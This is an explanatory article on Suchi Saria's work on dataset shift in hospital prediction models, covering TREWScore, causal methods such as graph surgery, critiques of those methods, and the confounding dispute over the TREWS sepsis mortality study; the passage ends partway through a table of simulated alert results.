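# Suchi Saria's influence on dataset shift research, and the criticism of her sepsis work

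## Dataset shift in hospital records, and the early models by Saria, Henry and Schulam

Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who builds machine-learning models that predict illness from hospital records. She earned her doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*, she holds an endowed chair at Johns Hopkins, directs its AI and health lab, and has joint appointments in computer science, medicine and health policy. She also founded Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical software. A medical model can work well on old records and badly on new patients, and three of her students worked on different parts of this problem. Katharine Henry built warning scores for sepsis, Peter Schulam worked on predicting how a patient would fare under a given treatment, and Adarsh Subbaswamy worked on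 designing models that stay accurate when a hospital changes.

### Sepsis, hospital records and dataset shift

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous stage, blood pressure stays very low even after doctors give fluids. PBS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Spot Hospitals' Silent Killer* puts US deaths from sepsis at about 250,000 a year and follows one patient whose mild foot infection turned into fatal septic shock almost unnoticed. Saria explains in it that sepsis often shows no obvious signs until organs have begun to fail. She also has a personal interest in sepsis because she lost a nephew to it.

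A warning system uses data from the electronic health record, the file that a hospital's software keeps on each patient, with vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes and billing codes. Some entries describe the patient's condition, such as a systolic blood pressure of 85, while others, called process-of-care variables, record what the staff did. For example, when a doctor orders a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, the order is a sign that somebody was already worried. A learning algorithm will use that order as readily as a blood pressure if it improves the prediction.

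That readiness becomes a problem under dataset shift. A model takes in information X and predicts an outcome Y, such as whether a patient gets septic shock. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of X and Y in the training records, P_train(X, Y), differs from the one among the patients the model is used on, P_use(X, Y). Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, while a second hospital runs the test on everyone who comes through the emergency department. An order is strong evidence of sepsis at the first hospital but almost none at the second, even though the disease is the same. A model trained at the first hospital and moved to the second will flag patients because they had a routine blood test.

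The example is invented, but real models can depend on staff behavior in this way. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used score from a vendor of hospital record software. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they had ordered a blood culture, because much of the model's apparent skill had come from the clinicians.

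Causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, help to locate this kind of problem. In the lactate example, one arrow runs from sepsis to the lactate level in the blood, another from sepsis to the doctor's suspicion, and a third from suspicion to the test order. A fourth runs from the hospital's testing policy to the test order. When the model moves to the second hospital, the way tests are ordered changes but the biology stays the same.

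The same diagrams show confounding, where a third factor affects both an action and the outcome, so that the two are associated even if the action does nothing. For example, doctors give intravenous fluids to the patients who look worst, and those patients also die more often, so fluids and death are associated in the raw records. Severity is the confounder, and the diagram has one arrow from severity to treatment and another from severity to death.

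### TREWScore

Henry was a PhD student in Saria's lab when the group published its first sepsis model (Medical Xpress, 2015). Screening tools at the time could detect patients who already had severe sepsis or shock. In *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*, Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria (2015) tried to identify patients who would go into shock later. They used the records of 16,234 intensive care patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2007. About 14% of these patients developed septic shock.

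The score comes from a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for estimating the time until an event. It gives the risk of shock at time t, for a patient with measurements X, as

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) · exp(Xβᵀ)

where λ₀(t) is a baseline risk common to all patients and β is a list of weights that the algorithm learns. The team offered it 54 candidate measurements. A penalty on the weights pushed the uninformative ones to zero and left 27, among them blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and kidney markers. The computer recalculated the score whenever a new measurement came in and flagged the patient the first time it crossed a threshold.

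On 3,011 patients held back for validation, TREWScore reached an AUC of 0.83. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) At the threshold the team chose, TREWScore flagged 85% of the patients who went on to develop shock (its sensitivity) and a third of those who never did, for a specificity of 67%. A routine screening protocol caught 74% of shock patients at a similar specificity. TREWScore's median warning came 28.2 hours before onset, and about two-thirds of the shock patients it flagged were flagged before any organ dysfunction had appeared.

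Those are good numbers for 2015, but fewer than a third of the flags would have been correct. The validation group included 455 patients who developed shock and 2,556 who did not, so the threshold implies roughly 390 correct flags and 840 false alarms.

TREWScore also includes an early attempt to account for treatment. If a patient with severe sepsis got a large dose of fluid and never went into shock, earlier models counted that patient as a negative case, although the fluid may have prevented the shock. Henry, Hager and colleagues treated the outcome as censored, meaning unknown from treatment onward. If a patient got fluids and went into shock anyway, they assumed that treatment might have delayed the onset. They therefore randomly drew plausible times at which shock would have begun without treatment, and used these to build 100 versions of the training data. They fitted a model to each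 version and averaged the predictions.

This is better than calling treated patients healthy. But a Cox model handles censoring correctly only if treated patients had the same risk as untreated patients with the same measurements. Doctors break that condition when they treat because of something they saw at the bedside. The paper describes a related limitation of its own evaluation, which leaves out the 42 validation patients whose outcome treatment had hidden.

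Validation on held-back patients also gives little evidence about how the model handles dataset shift, because the team split one hospital's patients at random. Both groups had the same doctors and laboratory and came from the same years. The team acknowledged this in the paper and called for tests at other hospitals, noting that sepsis care had probably changed since 2001. Saria has since made the general point more strongly, saying in *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, a 2026 episode of the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, that a model that performs well on past data is only the starting point.

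### The attempt to move TREWScore to Utrecht

In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (2022), Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues set out to bring TREWScore to the intensive care unit of the University Medical Center Utrecht. Before running the score, they compared 18,013 Utrecht stays from 2011 to 2019 with some 53,000 stays in MIMIC-III, a later and larger edition of the Boston database that Henry had used. They found obstacles with the patients, the predictors and the outcome.

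The patient populations differed widely. Sepsis occurred in 32% of the Boston stays and 14% of the Utrecht stays. Utrecht put 86% of its patients on mechanical ventilation, against 48% in Boston, and more of them died in hospital (13.6% against 11.6%). According to the Dutch group, the populations differ because the Netherlands reserves intensive care for more acutely ill patients, while American hospitals have proportionally more intensive care beds.

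The team in Utrecht could reproduce all but one of the 54 candidate predictors, but the work was laborious. Thirty-one were readily available, though eight of these relied on American billing codes and needed a substitute from a Dutch registry. Another seven needed a change of units. The team had to construct 14 from other data and extract one from free text. They could not reproduce the time since a patient's first organ dysfunction because the 2015 paper had not defined it clearly enough. Doctors in Utrecht have 24 hours to enter a patient's chronic illnesses into the registry, so a score calculated at admission would have to leave them out.

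The outcome also differed, even under the same written criteria for shock. Among patients with sepsis, 31% in Utrecht and 23% in Boston progressed to shock, and the median time to the first shock was 44.4 hours in Utrecht and 19.6 hours in Boston. Part of the gap may be due to how patients with sepsis were identified. Utrecht's clinicians assessed patients for it every day, whereas the Boston figures relied on billing codes, which staff assign in retrospect and sometimes get wrong.

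Niemantsverdriet and colleagues stopped at that point because they judged that the benefit to their hospital might not justify the effort. Their paper is good evidence that the two hospitals' data differ and that moving a model takes a lot of work. But they never ran TREWScore on Dutch patients, so the paper doesn't show that it predicts badly in Utrecht.

Shock occurred in about 4.4% of the Utrecht stays, compared with 15% of the patients in the 2015 validation group. By a rough calculation, this difference alone would have reduced the share of flags that were correct from just under a third to about one in ten, even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

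None of this applies directly to TREWS, the alert system that five Johns Hopkins hospitals later used. TREWScore and TREWS are easy to confuse, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Warning! Sepsis Ahead* states that the 2015 algorithm "now powers" TREWS. The developers' own account suggests that TREWS uses a different, later model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built on five years of records from three hospitals. This system targets sepsis, whereas TREWScore targeted septic shock. It also distinguishes several types of sepsis and corrects for other illnesses that can look like sepsis.

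### Predicting what happens without treatment

*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) is mainly about the treatment problem that TREWScore had handled by censoring. It starts from a finding that Caruana and colleagues had published two years earlier. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's doctors sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of its highest-risk patients.

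Caruana and colleagues proposed to find such relationships and repair them. Schulam and Saria argue that the fault lies deeper, in what an ordinary predictor estimates. Such a model learns P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the patient's data, and that quantity is an average over whatever treatments doctors chose:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, a) · P(a | X)

The first factor is how the patient responds to treatment a. The second is how often doctors give treatment a to patients like this one. If doctors start giving it more or less often, the prediction goes wrong, even if patients respond to it as before. Training only on untreated patients does not solve this problem, because doctors did not choose at random which patients to leave untreated.

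The useful quantity for a treatment decision is the counterfactual outcome Y[a], which would follow if doctors took action a. To judge how much danger a patient is in, doctors need Y[∅], the outcome if they do nothing. The pneumonia model instead predicted how asthmatics do under the care they usually get.

Hospital data are harder to model because measurements and treatments come at irregular times and influence each other. Schulam and Saria addressed this with the counterfactual Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of whole curves. Given a few measured points, it estimates a likely curve through and beyond them, with a band of uncertainty. Theirs is one part of a larger model of the patient's record, which has separate parts for when events occur, the value of each measurement, and which treatment doctors choose. They fit all the parts to the records together, so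 that the doctors' habits are modeled separately and do not distort the curve. To make a prediction, they use only the curve model and give it the treatment plan in question, which may be no treatment.

The method recovers the right answer under three assumptions:

- *Consistency.* The outcome on record for a patient who received a treatment is the outcome that this treatment would produce.
- *No unmeasured confounding, in continuous time.* The timing and choice of treatments did not depend on anything missing from the record that also predicts how the patient will do. A doctor who gives fluids because a patient looks grey, and does not write that down, violates it.
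- *Non-informative measurement times.* Given the patient's history, the fact that staff took a measurement at a certain moment carries no information about its value. For a test that doctors order on suspicion, such as lactate, this is hard to believe.

Schulam and Saria state plainly that no statistical test on the data can confirm these assumptions. Their plausibility has to come from medical knowledge.

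Schulam and Saria tested the method on simulated patients, because only a simulation can show what would have happened without treatment. Each patient had a health marker over 24 hours, with high values meaning good health, and each treatment raised it for two hours. The models had to predict at hour 12 how low the marker would fall if treatment stopped. Schulam and Saria trained an ordinary Gaussian process and the counterfactual one on data from three treatment policies, then tested all the resulting models on the same patients. Under policy A, simulated doctors treated patients more often when the marker was low. Under policy B, they treated patients more often when it was high. Policy C depended partly on the patient's hidden type, such as steadily declining or stable, which violates the method's assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding.

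| Training policy | Model | Average change in risk score from A | Agreement with A's ranking of patients (Kendall's τ) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0.853 |
| A | Counterfactual | 0 | 1 | 0.872 |
| B | Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| B | Counterfactual | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| C | Ordinary | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| C | Counterfactual | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the switch from policy A to policy B changed the ordinary model's risk score for the same patient by about 0.08 on average, while the counterfactual model's score hardly changed. Under policy C, the counterfactual model lost most of this advantage. It still had the higher AUC, but its ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's did.

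The simulation also favored both models, because the patients' curves came from a mixture of three Gaussian processes and both models had that same form. Neither was tested on a disease that behaves differently from its equations. Within that limit, the experiment still shows that a change in doctors' habits is enough to destabilize an ordinary risk score even when everything else is in order, and that accounting for treatment fixes the problem, provided that the record contains the reasons for treatment.

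The evidence from real patients is weaker. Schulam and Saria fitted the model to 428 intensive care patients with signs of kidney failure, using the times of three kinds of dialysis and blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The model predicted later creatinine levels under the care patients actually received somewhat better than a version that ignored treatment. It also produced believable curves for what would have happened if dialysis had stopped early, but Schulam and Saria acknowledge that nobody could check those curves without an experiment on the ward.

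A supplement to the paper restates the assumptions as a causal graph. Some hidden causes may influence when and how doctors treat patients, and others may influence how patients fare, but no hidden cause may influence both. The graph shows which arrows the method relies on, so readers can debate each one. Subbaswamy's later work on changing hospitals starts from similar graphs.

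## Causal methods for models that must work in a changed hospital, and how they spread

The counterfactual Gaussian process keeps doctors' habits out of a prediction as long as the record contains their reasons for treating. Records often lack those reasons, and developers seldom know in advance which hospitals will use a model. Most remedies for dataset shift needed data from the new hospital so that developers could reweight the old records to resemble the new ones. Subbaswamy worked with Schulam and Saria on models that a developer could train at one hospital and use at another without seeing any of the second hospital's data.

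They drew on two earlier lines of work. In 2011, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied when a causal finding from one population also holds in another, a question they called transportability. They added square nodes to causal graphs, each pointing at a variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published a method that compares data from several environments to find variables whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all of them. Other researchers soon adapted it to prediction. Subbaswamy and his coauthors credit both groups and use Pearl and Bareinboim's type of graph.

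### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call their method graph surgery. It has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of how the data came about, using medical knowledge.
2. Mark the mutable variables, such as whether a doctor prescribes a certain drug.
3. Delete every arrow into a mutable variable. The new graph describes an imaginary hospital where doctors give the drug without regard to the patient's condition.
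4. Predict from the distribution that holds in this imaginary hospital, called the interventional distribution, if the training data are enough to compute it.

In an invented example, disease T affects 20% of patients, and both T and a drug M affect whether a patient has low blood pressure, Y. Among patients on the drug, 50% of those with the disease have low blood pressure, as do 20% of those without it. These figures are the same at every hospital, but prescribing is mutable, meaning it can differ between hospitals. Hospital A gives the drug to 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, while hospital B gives it to half of each group. How likely is a treated patient with low blood pressure to have the disease?

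An ordinary model trained at A learns

P(T | Y, M) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.090 / 0.106 ≈ 0.85

The correct answer at B is much lower:

P(T | Y, M) = (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.050 / 0.130 ≈ 0.38

Graph surgery deletes the arrow from the disease to the drug, and the prescribing rates drop out of the formula. In the usual notation, do(M) marks a variable that has lost its incoming arrows:

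P(T | Y, do(M)) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 0.38

A's records are enough to estimate every number in that last formula, and the result is the same at both hospitals. It equals the correct answer at B because B's doctors happen to prescribe without regard to the disease.

The table compares how the two models, both trained at A, perform on treated patients with low blood pressure. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a well one.

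| Model trained at A | Predicted probability of disease | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Graph surgery | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The surgery model is stable because it ignores the prescription, but this makes it less accurate at A. Doctors there treat mostly the sick, so the prescription is strong evidence of disease. Suppose each hospital sees 1,000 patients and raises an alarm when the probability passes 50%. At A, 106 patients are on the drug and have low pressure, and 90 of them are sick. The surgery model flags none of them. At B, 130 patients fit the same description, and the ordinary model flags them all, although 80 are well. A hospital whose prescribing never changed would be better off with the ordinary model.

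The older way to make a model stable under dataset shift is to drop variables until the remaining ones have a stable relationship to the outcome, which Subbaswamy and his coauthors call graph pruning. In the example, pruning would drop every variable, because the drug depends on the prescribing policy and blood pressure depends on the drug. Every patient would then get the base rate of 20%. Surgery can still use blood pressure, which raises the estimate to 38%. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proved that surgery gives a stable model wherever pruning does, and in some cases where pruning finds no usable variables.

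The example assumes that the disease is equally common at both hospitals, which was not true of sepsis in Boston and Utrecht. A developer who expects such differences has to mark the disease itself as mutable. The method then discards the base rate and starts by treating disease and no disease as equally likely. For the same patient, it gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. This estimate is the same at every hospital, but it is too low for A and far too high for B.

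The fourth step can also fail, because hidden variables may make the interventional distribution impossible to compute. In the paper's example, doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has recorded who smokes. Surgery still works there, because smoking affects the patient's chest pain only through the cancer and the aspirin. But suppose that, in the example above, frail patients get drug M more often and tend to have low blood pressure, and frailty isn't recorded. A's data wouldn't be enough to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of frailty, so the method would have to fall back on the base rate.

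An algorithm from earlier causal research checks whether a graph allows the calculation. Subbaswamy and his coauthors run it on every subset of the non-mutable variables and keep the model that predicts best on held-out data from the training hospital. They proved that any model the search returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery model exists. Both proofs assume that the graph is right. The search also slows quickly with more variables, since 20 variables have about a million subsets.

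In simulations based on the aspirin example, an ordinary regression's error grew quickly as prescribing moved away from the training data, while the surgery model's error stayed flat. The ordinary regression did better when conditions were close to those in training.

The real-data test used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and treated a season as the new environment. The researchers had to guess the causal graph. Surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests. It had lower error than ordinary regression in four tests and higher error in the other four, and in its worst case its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for regression. A competing method that guards only against shifts of limited size was best or tied for best in the five tests where surgery did not have the lowest error. The simulations show that the mathematics works when the graph is correct, but the bicycle results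 are at best weak evidence that surgery helps when the graph is a guess.

### Correcting measurements, comparing methods and testing for stability

A few months earlier, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, had tried to correct measurements for the effects of treatment. If a patient takes a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model estimates the size of the drop and adds it back. The result is the pressure the patient would have had without the drug, which no longer depends on which patients are prescribed it. The method assumes that the effects of the disease and the drugs add up, which would be false for a drug that works differently in septic patients.

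Subbaswamy and Saria tested the idea on 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had sepsis that disturbed blood clotting, using a causal graph that Henry helped draw. The measurement to correct was a clotting test, which drugs such as anticoagulants also affect. To create a dataset shift, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment a misleading sign of sepsis. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds many true cases with few false alarms. The ordinary model fell from 0.45 on the distorted data to 0.24 on the original population. The corrected model started lower, at 0.38, but fell only to 0.30. This is the same trade-off as in the example of hospitals A and B, now with real measurements, although the researchers designed the shift to be of the kind their method removes.

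Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, showed how these methods relate to each other. The *Journal of Causal Inference* published a later version in 2022. Every method in the comparison gets its stability by disabling unstable arrows in the graph, using one of three operators:

- *Conditioning* means choosing which variables the model may use. It is the crudest operator, because dropping a variable also loses its stable connections to the outcome. But the training data are always enough to estimate the result.
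- *Intervening*, as in graph surgery, deletes all the arrows into a variable and keeps those that leave it. Hidden variables can make the result impossible to compute.
- *Computing a counterfactual*, as in counterfactual normalization, can delete a single arrow. It needs the strongest assumptions, including the form of the equations that link the variables.

The same paper returned to the bicycle data and compared an unstable random forest, which used all the weather variables, with a stable one, which used only humidity and wind speed. In seasons outside the training data, the unstable model had a lower average error (51 against 58), but its errors varied more, with a range of 105 against 35. Subbaswamy and his coauthors concluded that stable models protect against the worst case, while unstable ones can do better in a typical new environment. They suggested that the worst case may deserve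 priority where safety is at stake.

Whether a hospital should accept that exchange depends on how badly the ordinary model could fail. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a stress test to estimate this from one hospital's data. The user sorts the variables into three groups: mutable ones W, ones that must keep their distribution Z, and the rest V. The data then factor as

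P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

and only the middle factor may change. The test searches for the group of patients, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst, while keeping the distribution of Z as it was. Smaller groups correspond to larger shifts. The test can't cover situations that never occur in the data, so records from an emergency department reveal little about an intensive care unit.

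They applied the stress test to sepsis models trained on 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, the patients were similar but doctors ordered the lab test for 23% of them. The stress test used only the first hospital's data to estimate the ordinary model's accuracy under a shift of that size, and the estimate roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. A model trained with graph surgery held up better under simulated changes in ordering, but the difference was statistically significant only for the worst-off tenth of patients or smaller groups.

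The experiment supports the stress test more than it supports graph surgery. Doubling the ordering rate lowered the ordinary model's accuracy only slightly, and the researchers judged that model safe under a wide range of ordering habits. But accuracy is a crude measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 98% of the time.

### The evidence that causal models do no better

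Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal prediction on 16 tasks, including diabetes, sepsis, hospital deaths, income and voting. Each dataset had natural domains, such as racial groups for diabetes. Nastl and Hardt used published research and medical advice to sort the variables. Former smoking counted as a cause of diabetes, and high blood pressure as one of its effects. A broader set of "arguably causal" variables included those, like obesity, that may be both a cause and an effect. They trained a range of models on each set of variables and measured the models' accuracy in the original domain and in a new one.

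Models that used all the variables were more accurate than the causal models on every task, in both the original and the new domain. Their accuracy also fell no more than the causal models' did in the new domain. Adding variables affected by the outcome to those that cause it improved accuracy in new domains. Algorithms designed to learn stable relationships from several environments did no better than standard models restricted to causal variables.

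The causal sets were sometimes tiny, with 5 of 40 variables for sepsis and 5 of 7,491 for hospital deaths, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. But the broader set also lost accuracy, including for hospital deaths, where it had 1,445 variables. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, but that real data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They ask supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

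Nastl and Hardt cite graph surgery but do not test it, so we can only infer how much of this applies to the method. Graph surgery can use effects of the outcome as well as causes. In the example above, the only useful variable is blood pressure, an *effect* of the disease, so a model limited to causes could not use it. The finding that effects of the outcome help in new domains therefore fits with graph surgery. It does not show that surgery would have beaten the models that used every variable, and with thousands of variables, nobody could draw a reliable graph or search all the subsets.

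In a reply published in 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues questioned whether benchmark datasets like these contain the harmful shifts that causal methods guard against. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite Salaudeen's work for the point that many approaches do well when a shift is weak. They add that an unstable relationship may be useful in a new hospital, but that developers can't verify this in advance.

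The two sides largely agree about weak shifts. Nastl and Hardt cite the 2022 version of the three-operator paper for the point that a causal model can do worse than others when conditions change only a little, and in their own simulations causal variables gave the best results only after a strong shift. The two sides disagree about how often strong shifts occur in practice. Saria's group could have shown one in its two-hospital sepsis test, but the ordinary model's performance fell only a little. The group's theory explains how a prediction can fail when doctors change their habits, but these experiments do not establish that graph surgery improves hospital models under the shifts that usually occur.

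### Influence on doctors, researchers and regulators

The best-known example of a strong shift appeared in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant, and the model was raising spurious alerts. Saria was the letter's senior author, and a co-author chaired the committee that decided to switch the model off. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes later research that found the same problem across four health systems, where sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

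The letter's main contribution is a 14-question checklist for doctors and hospital committees about changes in technology, patients and behavior. The questions cover, for instance, whether the hospital has new measuring devices or a new way of ordering tests. For most changes, Finlayson and colleagues recommend monitoring the model and retraining or adjusting it. They propose shift-stable algorithms for two of the 14: a move to a new kind of clinic and a change in clinical practice. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites the counterfactual Gaussian process and graph surgery for these algorithms.

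Graph surgery would probably not have prevented the failure in Michigan. A developer has to mark in advance which mechanisms may change, and before 2020 few would have marked the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The letter suggests temporarily switching off or retraining a model after such an unexpected event.

The letter spread the vocabulary of dataset shift beyond machine learning. For example, Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* uses the letter and the failure of the Epic model to explain the concept to a health care audience. Saria and Subbaswamy had also taught a tutorial on safe and reliable machine learning at a 2019 conference on fairness and accountability.

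The 2026 framework by Butler and colleagues, most of them at British universities, builds on the group's papers. They credit Subbaswamy and Saria with the idea of planning for a shift before it happens, and use graphs with square nodes for whatever differs between sites. One of their examples is a model that recognizes skin cancer in photographs. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious spot, and how freely they do so varies between clinics, so a model can learn to detect the ink. Another example is a model that predicts the course of dementia in patients whose chance of getting the drug donepezil depends on the clinic. But Butler and colleagues do not adopt graph surgery as a general solution. They warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and treat stable models as a baseline to compare with other approaches.

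The work also has links to the FDA, which funded the stress test with a grant of $97,144. The paper's example of a user is an FDA reviewer. After his doctorate, Subbaswamy joined the FDA as a research scientist in the division that deals with imaging and software reliability. His publications from 2024 include work on how to monitor algorithms already in use and, with Saria, a method for finding groups of patients on whom a model may perform poorly. He has since become an assistant professor at the University of Maryland School of Pharmacy. Subbaswamy continued to work on the group's questions at the agency, but neither the grant nor his job there is evidence that the FDA requires developers to use causal graphs.

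## The TREWS study without randomization, and the dispute over confounding

From 2018, five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area used TREWS in routine care. Saria's group published three papers on the results in July 2022. One reported fewer deaths among patients whose doctors responded quickly to the alert. Within weeks, critics replied that confounding could explain the difference.

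### How TREWS works at the bedside

TREWS calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and the patient's history. When the score is high enough, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the hospital's software, without interrupting the doctor. Clicking on the icon opens a page that lists the measurements behind the score and stars the most influential ones. To choose which measurements to star, the software replaces each one with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes.

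The doctor can then confirm the alert, dismiss it, or pause it until more information comes in. Confirming it records that the doctor suspects an infection and thinks the patient has sepsis. The doctor can also order treatment from the same page.

The team used the same model at all five hospitals but set the alert threshold separately for each, so that TREWS would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases. This is a much simpler way to allow for differences between hospitals than graph surgery.

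Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, where clinicians had wanted alerts they could check against the patient's condition. The developers therefore designed TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. The delay probably helped clinicians trust the system, but it also gave them more time to suspect sepsis on their own.

In 2022, Henry, Adams and colleagues reported on 469,419 hospital visits in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. Of these visits, 9,805 involved sepsis according to criteria the researchers applied afterwards. TREWS flagged 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts, 73% of them within three hours, whereas users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

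Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The positive predictive value was only about a quarter by the researchers' own criteria for sepsis, which patients met in 8,033 of the 31,591 TREWS alerts. The figures differ because clinicians also confirmed many alerts for patients who did not meet those criteria.

Among sepsis patients who were not yet on antibiotics, the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This difference can't be taken as the time that TREWS saves, since the comparison group included patients whose doctors had dismissed the alert because they did not think the patient had sepsis. A doctor who has just recorded a suspected infection will usually order antibiotics sooner than one who has ruled it out, with or without an alert.

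### The comparison behind the mortality figure

The paper on deaths was *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022). TREWS monitored 590,736 patient encounters, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics, since a later alert could hardly have sped up treatment.

The researchers divided these patients by how the clinician responded to the alert. In 4,220 cases a clinician confirmed it within three hours, and 14.6% of those patients died in hospital. In the other 2,657 cases the clinician confirmed it later, dismissed it or never evaluated it, and 19.2% died. Adjusting for how ill the patients were, their other diseases and similar factors reduced the difference from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). That is a relative reduction in mortality of 18.2%, although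 the paper's abstract gives 18.7%.

TREWS was running for all of these patients, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or absent confirmation. Even if the adjustment were perfect, the 3.3 points would be the effect of responding promptly to an alert. Estimating the effect of installing TREWS would require knowing how many of the 4,220 patients would have been recognized just as quickly without it, and counting any harm to patients outside the analysis, such as those who got unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm.

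The researchers were more careful about causation than much of the coverage. They described an association and called for large randomized trials to confirm it, while Scientific American's headline, *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, presented it as an effect. Roy Adams, the lead author, specializes in causal inference. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* describes a possible confounder. A patient whose alert goes unanswered for more than three hours may have an overwhelmed care team, which could be dangerous with or without TREWS.

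Henry's adoption study had already found another possible source of confounding. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert for a sepsis patient when the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual. Such patients may well do worse regardless of the software, and dismissing the alert put them in the comparison group.

### An alert that fires at random

In August 2022, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that the result was "likely to be severely biased". Most of them worked at the University of California San Diego, and two had founded a company in the same field. They made their case with a causal graph, the tool that Saria's group had recommended for building models.

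In their graph, normal care starts when a patient arrives. Staff take vital signs, somebody becomes worried and orders a lactate test, and treatment follows. This process leads to early antibiotics and also makes a clinician likely to confirm an alert that happens to appear around the same time. Prompt confirmation and survival therefore share a cause, which creates what causal researchers call a backdoor path between them. Adjusting for that cause closes the path. The cohort study had adjusted for abnormal lactate results, but not for whether anyone had ordered the test.

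To show how large the bias could be, Nemati and colleagues invented an alert that contained no information about sepsis. They applied it to old emergency department records from San Diego and from Grady Hospital in Atlanta, in three steps:

1. Starting from the patient's arrival, flip a fair coin repeatedly and raise the alert at the first heads.
2. Of the patients who already have a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment, put a random 60% in the study arm. This stands in for prompt confirmation.
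3. Put everyone else in the control arm, including patients without a lactate result.

As in the TREWS study, they kept only sepsis patients who got their first antibiotic after the alert, and within 24 hours of it.

| Hospital | Arm | Patients | Median hours to antibiotics | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Study | 658 | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| San Diego | Control | 2,745 | 4.6 | 6.4% |
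| Atlanta | Study | 1,614 | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| Atlanta | Control | 5,942 | 3.3 | 5.1% |

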